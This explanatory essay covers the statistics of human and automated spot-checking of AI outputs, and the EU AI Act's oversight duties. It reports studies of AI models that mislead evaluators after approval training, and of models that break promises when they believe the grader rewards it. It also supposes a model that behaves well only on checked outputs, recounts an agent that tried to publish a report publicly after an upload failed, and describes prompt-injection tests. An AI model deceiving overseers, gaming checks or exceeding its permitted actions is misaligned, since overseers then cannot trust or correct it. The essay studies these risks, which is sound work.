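Lijo's rule for when to stop checking assumes that the reviewer notices every error (*s* = 1). After 300 checks that find no errors, such a reviewer can put the error rate below about 1%. A reviewer who notices 40% of errors can only put it below about 2.5%, and would need 750 such checks to get down to 1%. The audit of brain-scan grades found no grade out of 272 that was wrong about whether a claim had support. The rate of such mistakes is therefore below about 1.1% if the auditors noticed every one, but could be as high as 2.8% if they noticed 40%.

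The average number of errors a reviewer catches depends on the product of *v*, the share of outputs checked, and *s*, the share of errors noticed in those checks, so the same proportional fall in either reduces it equally. But a fall in *s* is more dangerous because it doesn't appear in the records. Suppose a company produces 3,000 outputs a month and its reviewers are supposed to check 10% of them. If they check only 3%, the log lists 90 checks instead of 300, and the correctly calculated upper bound on the error rate is 3.3% instead of 1%. A manager can see the problem and fix it. If the reviewers still do 300 checks but notice 40% of errors instead of all of them, the log looks complete and the manager still reports a bound of 1%.

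Error records may look better when reviewers are tired, because tired reviewers report fewer errors. A manager who takes this as evidence of a better model may cut the number of checks, and fewer checks find fewer errors. This is the missing-feedback loop at the scale of a company. Planted errors can interrupt it by showing how many errors reviewers miss.

### Errors that are not spread at random

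The formulas assume a random sample, but people left to choose their own rarely do so at random. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the system's, which saves no work. Participants also considered choosing tests with zero or full marks, borderline cases, or tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Checking borderline cases may be a good way to protect students from an unfair fail, but the error rate among them is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest.

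Choosing the outputs that the model was least sure about has a similar weakness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that the sample can then contain too few of the errors the model was confident about. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example of how much the choice of sample matters when people audit an automated rater. For one kind of prompt, the rater's positive labels were right in 66.7% of 81 hard cases, but in 23 of 24 cases (96%) in a representative sample. Both figures are correct for their samples, but quoting the first as the rater's general accuracy would badly understate it.

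Letting a computer draw the sample solves this problem, but errors can also cluster by kind. Suppose a reviewer always notices four kinds of error and never notices a fifth, such as a plausible but false legal citation. If all five are equally common, her average catch rate is 80%. Now suppose a faulty update produces 20 bad outputs, all of one kind. With a check rate of 10%, her chance of catching at least one is 70%, not the 81% in the table. If she checks every output, the formula gives a chance of almost 100%, but her real chance is only 80%, because she would miss all 20 errors if they were of the fifth kind.

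A second reviewer with different blind spots would help in that case, but one with the same training as the first might add nothing. An AI critic might also add nothing if it learned from the same data as the model it criticizes.

### Training that shapes the errors

Unlike factory defects, errors in AI systems can become harder to see as people reject them, because developers train models on people's verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to earn human approval and compared how well people could judge the models' answers before and after this training.

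In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Training made the evaluators approve more answers, but barely made the answers more correct. It also reduced the share of wrong answers that they refused to accept, which is their catch rate:

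| Task and source of the training signal | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same kind of task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Choosing between the two reading answers at random would reject half of the wrong ones. After training, the evaluators rejected clearly fewer than half. If checkers review 10% of outputs and 20 outputs are bad, the fall shown in the top row would cut the chance of catching at least one bad output from 70% to 51%.

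The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed more of the full set of tests than before. A manager who tracked only the time spent and tests written would not have noticed the problem.

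If reviewers at a company miss more errors in December than in January, they may have become less attentive through habit or boredom, or the company may have installed a model whose errors are harder to spot. Planting the same errors in both months would help to separate these causes, because the difficulty of spotting the planted errors stays the same.

The experiment used two tasks, strict time limits and models that were small even in 2024, so its percentages do not carry over to current systems. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct, and those models misled people far less often. The harm came from rewarding models for human approval where it differed from correctness. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check their own models could be fooled in the same way as the evaluators.

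Automated graders now supply much of the training signal, and models can learn to seek high scores from them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks high scores behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

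Højmark and colleagues tested how much a model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. During a coding task, both copies had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish. The belief about the grader made far more difference to a version from late in the run, which broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

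Finished products may behave better, since the models tested lacked safety training. But the result still makes checked outputs weaker evidence about unchecked ones. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model in everyday use as a grader. Suppose a model can detect which 10% of its outputs people will examine, and makes errors in 0.5% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is then 4.6%. A reviewer who checks 300 outputs and notices every error still has a 22% chance of finding none, and would then report an error rate below 1%.

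If developers draw the sample at random after the model has finished, and from ordinary work rather than special tests, the model has no information about which outputs people will see. Random sampling does not help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, however, so they would still miss errors of the kind Wen and colleagues found.

### Where to spend people's attention

People who accept these limits disagree about what reviewers should do. Bodkin and colleagues want reviewers to keep understanding the work. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick an important piece of AI research or engineering and the people responsible explain it without help from AI, as in an oral thesis defense. Between them, the staff must know in depth its design, what it does and how they made it. They need only be familiar with the main findings, and they don't have to explain a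 model's behavior beyond what the field knows. If they fail, work on that project stops until they fix the problem, and repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

Such an audit is a spot check on the reviewers instead of the outputs. Nobody can pass it just by clicking "approve". Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. However, the auditors schedule a meeting after choosing the work, so staff could study the code the night before, and the audit would not show whether they understood it when they approved it. Nobody has trialled the proposal yet.

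Another view is that people should review only plans and decisions with serious consequences. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that people don't need to approve every action, provided they can intervene when it matters. From a sample of about a million actions by agents on its public programming interface, the company estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed only those actions would probably read them more carefully than a stream of routine prompts, given the earlier evidence about rare but relevant alerts.

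Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. The company points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, so these figures are estimates.

Reviewing an agent's plan also doesn't cover what the agent does if the plan fails. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A person who had approved the upload would have had no reason to expect this. An automatic reviewer blocked the attempt to publish.

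That reviewer is the basis of the third position, which is to hand routine checks to software. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it began extending the reviewer to most of its Claude apps. The reviewer examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the old approval prompts return. The reviewer also ignores standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code.

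The case for the change rests largely on people's poor performance in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. The software blocked far more of the commands than the paid testers did, and it did not get worse in longer sessions. The software developer Simon Willison, writing the day after the announcement, agreed that constant confirmation prompts do not make people safe, but he noted that the software still missed 11% and asked for more independent verification. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

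A company can apply each of the three positions to different work, so they conflict less than they seem to. The harder disagreement is about people's ability to step in. A user whose prompts return after the 20th block has not followed what the agent was doing, yet must judge an action that software flagged as suspicious. She may pay more attention to each prompt because there are fewer of them, but she may also know too little about the session to judge the action well.

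### Who checks the automatic reviewer

When software takes over checking an AI agent's actions, people spot-check the actions the software allowed, where dangerous ones are harder to find. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the software blocks 89% of the dangerous ones. About 110 dangerous actions get through, among some 999,000 harmless ones. To have a 95% chance of finding even one by random sampling, a person who notices every dangerous action she checks would have to check about 27,000 allowed actions, or about 68,000 if she notices only 40% of them. She would also notice a smaller share because of the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they rarely see them.

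Testing the automated reviewer with planted dangerous actions takes far less work. If a company plants 100 a week, a reviewer that misses 11% will usually miss between 5 and 17 of them, so a rise to 22% would soon stand out. Software does not get bored or notice a test as a person may, although a sufficiently capable reviewer could notice one. However, the planted actions have to resemble real ones.

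Anthropic's published tests show how difficult that is. It worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After improvements, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the figure is not a miss rate for ordinary use.

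Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. With the reviewer on, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule for clean checks would put the success rate below 0.4%. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, the test amounts to 72 clean checks, and the upper bound is about 4%. Even with the reviewer off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test could hardly measure what the reviewer added. Willison doubts any such reviewer could stop an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download a harmless-sounding tool that steals the user's data.

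How often to repeat such tests depends on what has changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the records of work it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. A company that replaces its agent would therefore have to retest the reviewer, even if the reviewer is the same. The paper recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities and monitoring the result with a confidence sequence, a running margin of error that stays valid however often someone checks it. An ordinary margin of error is valid for one planned look, so a manager who checks it every morning will sooner or later see a false alarm or false reassurance. The procedure has not yet been tried on real agents with live AI judges.

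Where an AI judge estimates an error rate, people can correct the estimate. If the judge flags a share *q* of all outputs, including a share *a* of the wrong ones and a share *b* of the right ones, the true error rate is

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

For example, if a judge flags 12% of outputs, with *a* = 89% and *b* = 5%, the implied error rate is 8.3%. People have to measure *a* and *b* by labeling a sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* works out when this takes less human labor than having people audit the outputs directly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that human ratings are most useful for the kinds of output where the AI judge's ratings predict them poorly.

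All such corrections assume that the human labels are correct, so errors that human reviewers miss also make the corrected rate too low. An automatic reviewer can reduce the number of outputs that people must check, but each human check then has a larger effect on the corrected rate.

Software is also a poor substitute for people in some work. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading AI models to compare pairs of research designs that were identical except for a flaw planted in one of them. The models missed many of the flaws, and their answers changed with the order in which they read the designs. They favored specific, conventional designs, even when those features contained the flaw. *Tampered ML* describes its results as optimistic because real reviews have no flawless version of the design for comparison.

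### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to take automation bias into account. These systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on that output.

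The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts it on December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in education. For AI that is a regulated product or part of one, the duty starts on August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

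Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see several weaknesses in how the law handles automation bias. It requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, not that anyone prevent it. It places this duty on the provider, although the bias arises in the organization that uses the system and depends partly on how that organization arranges the work. Article 26(2) requires the organization to choose competent overseers but does not mention automation bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased one would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the law should refer to current research on automation bias.

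Awareness alone may achieve little. In the Berlin experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a warning that the aid might fail helped students much less than experiencing a failure. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require anyone to measure that share. An organization that planted errors and recorded how many its overseers caught could at least show a regulator how well they perform.

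For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two independent reviewers who each miss 60% of false matches would together miss 36%. If the same resemblance fools both, the second reviewer would catch far fewer of the false matches that the first missed.

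In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He argued that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin.

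This argument is strongest where the algorithm should not be making the decision at all, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot correct a bad policy. It is weaker where people have shown that they can find errors, as the German radiologists did with occasional alerts. Evidence is needed in both cases, so a company that claims human oversight of its agents should be able to say what share of known errors its overseers catch.

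### From ordinary users to paid overseers

Most evidence on how checking changes comes from people using a tool for their own work. Paid overseers differ from these users in how often they check and how often they catch errors, but the two differences are not the same.

An employer can fix an overseer's check rate and see from the log whether she keeps to it. Findings about people who choose whether to check, such as Google users who rarely open the sources of an AI summary, are therefore a poor guide to how often she will check. Findings about how many errors people catch are more relevant to her, because the prevalence effect and complacency also occur in professionals. Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators and, in the reading task, paid them twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, but the trained models still misled them.

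Overseers have some advantages. Checking is their main task, and people in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues did better when they had no other task. Overseers may also feel more accountable than Anthropic's testers did.

Overseers also face conditions that ordinary users don't. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green's observation that they often have tight schedules and many cases. At three minutes per answer, the limit in the reading experiment, a rater would get through 140 answers in a seven-hour day, almost five times as many as the office worker's 30 drafts. If attention falls with the number of outputs, hers would fall as far in a week as the office worker's would in more than a month. She also knows less than a user does about what each output is for. A programmer who knows her own project may notice that an agent has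 deleted the wrong file, but an outside rater sees only a valid command.

The direction of the laboratory findings on missed errors thus probably carries over to paid overseers, but the size and speed of any decline do not. To measure those, researchers would have to plant comparable errors in the same raters' work over many months, as airports already do with their screeners.
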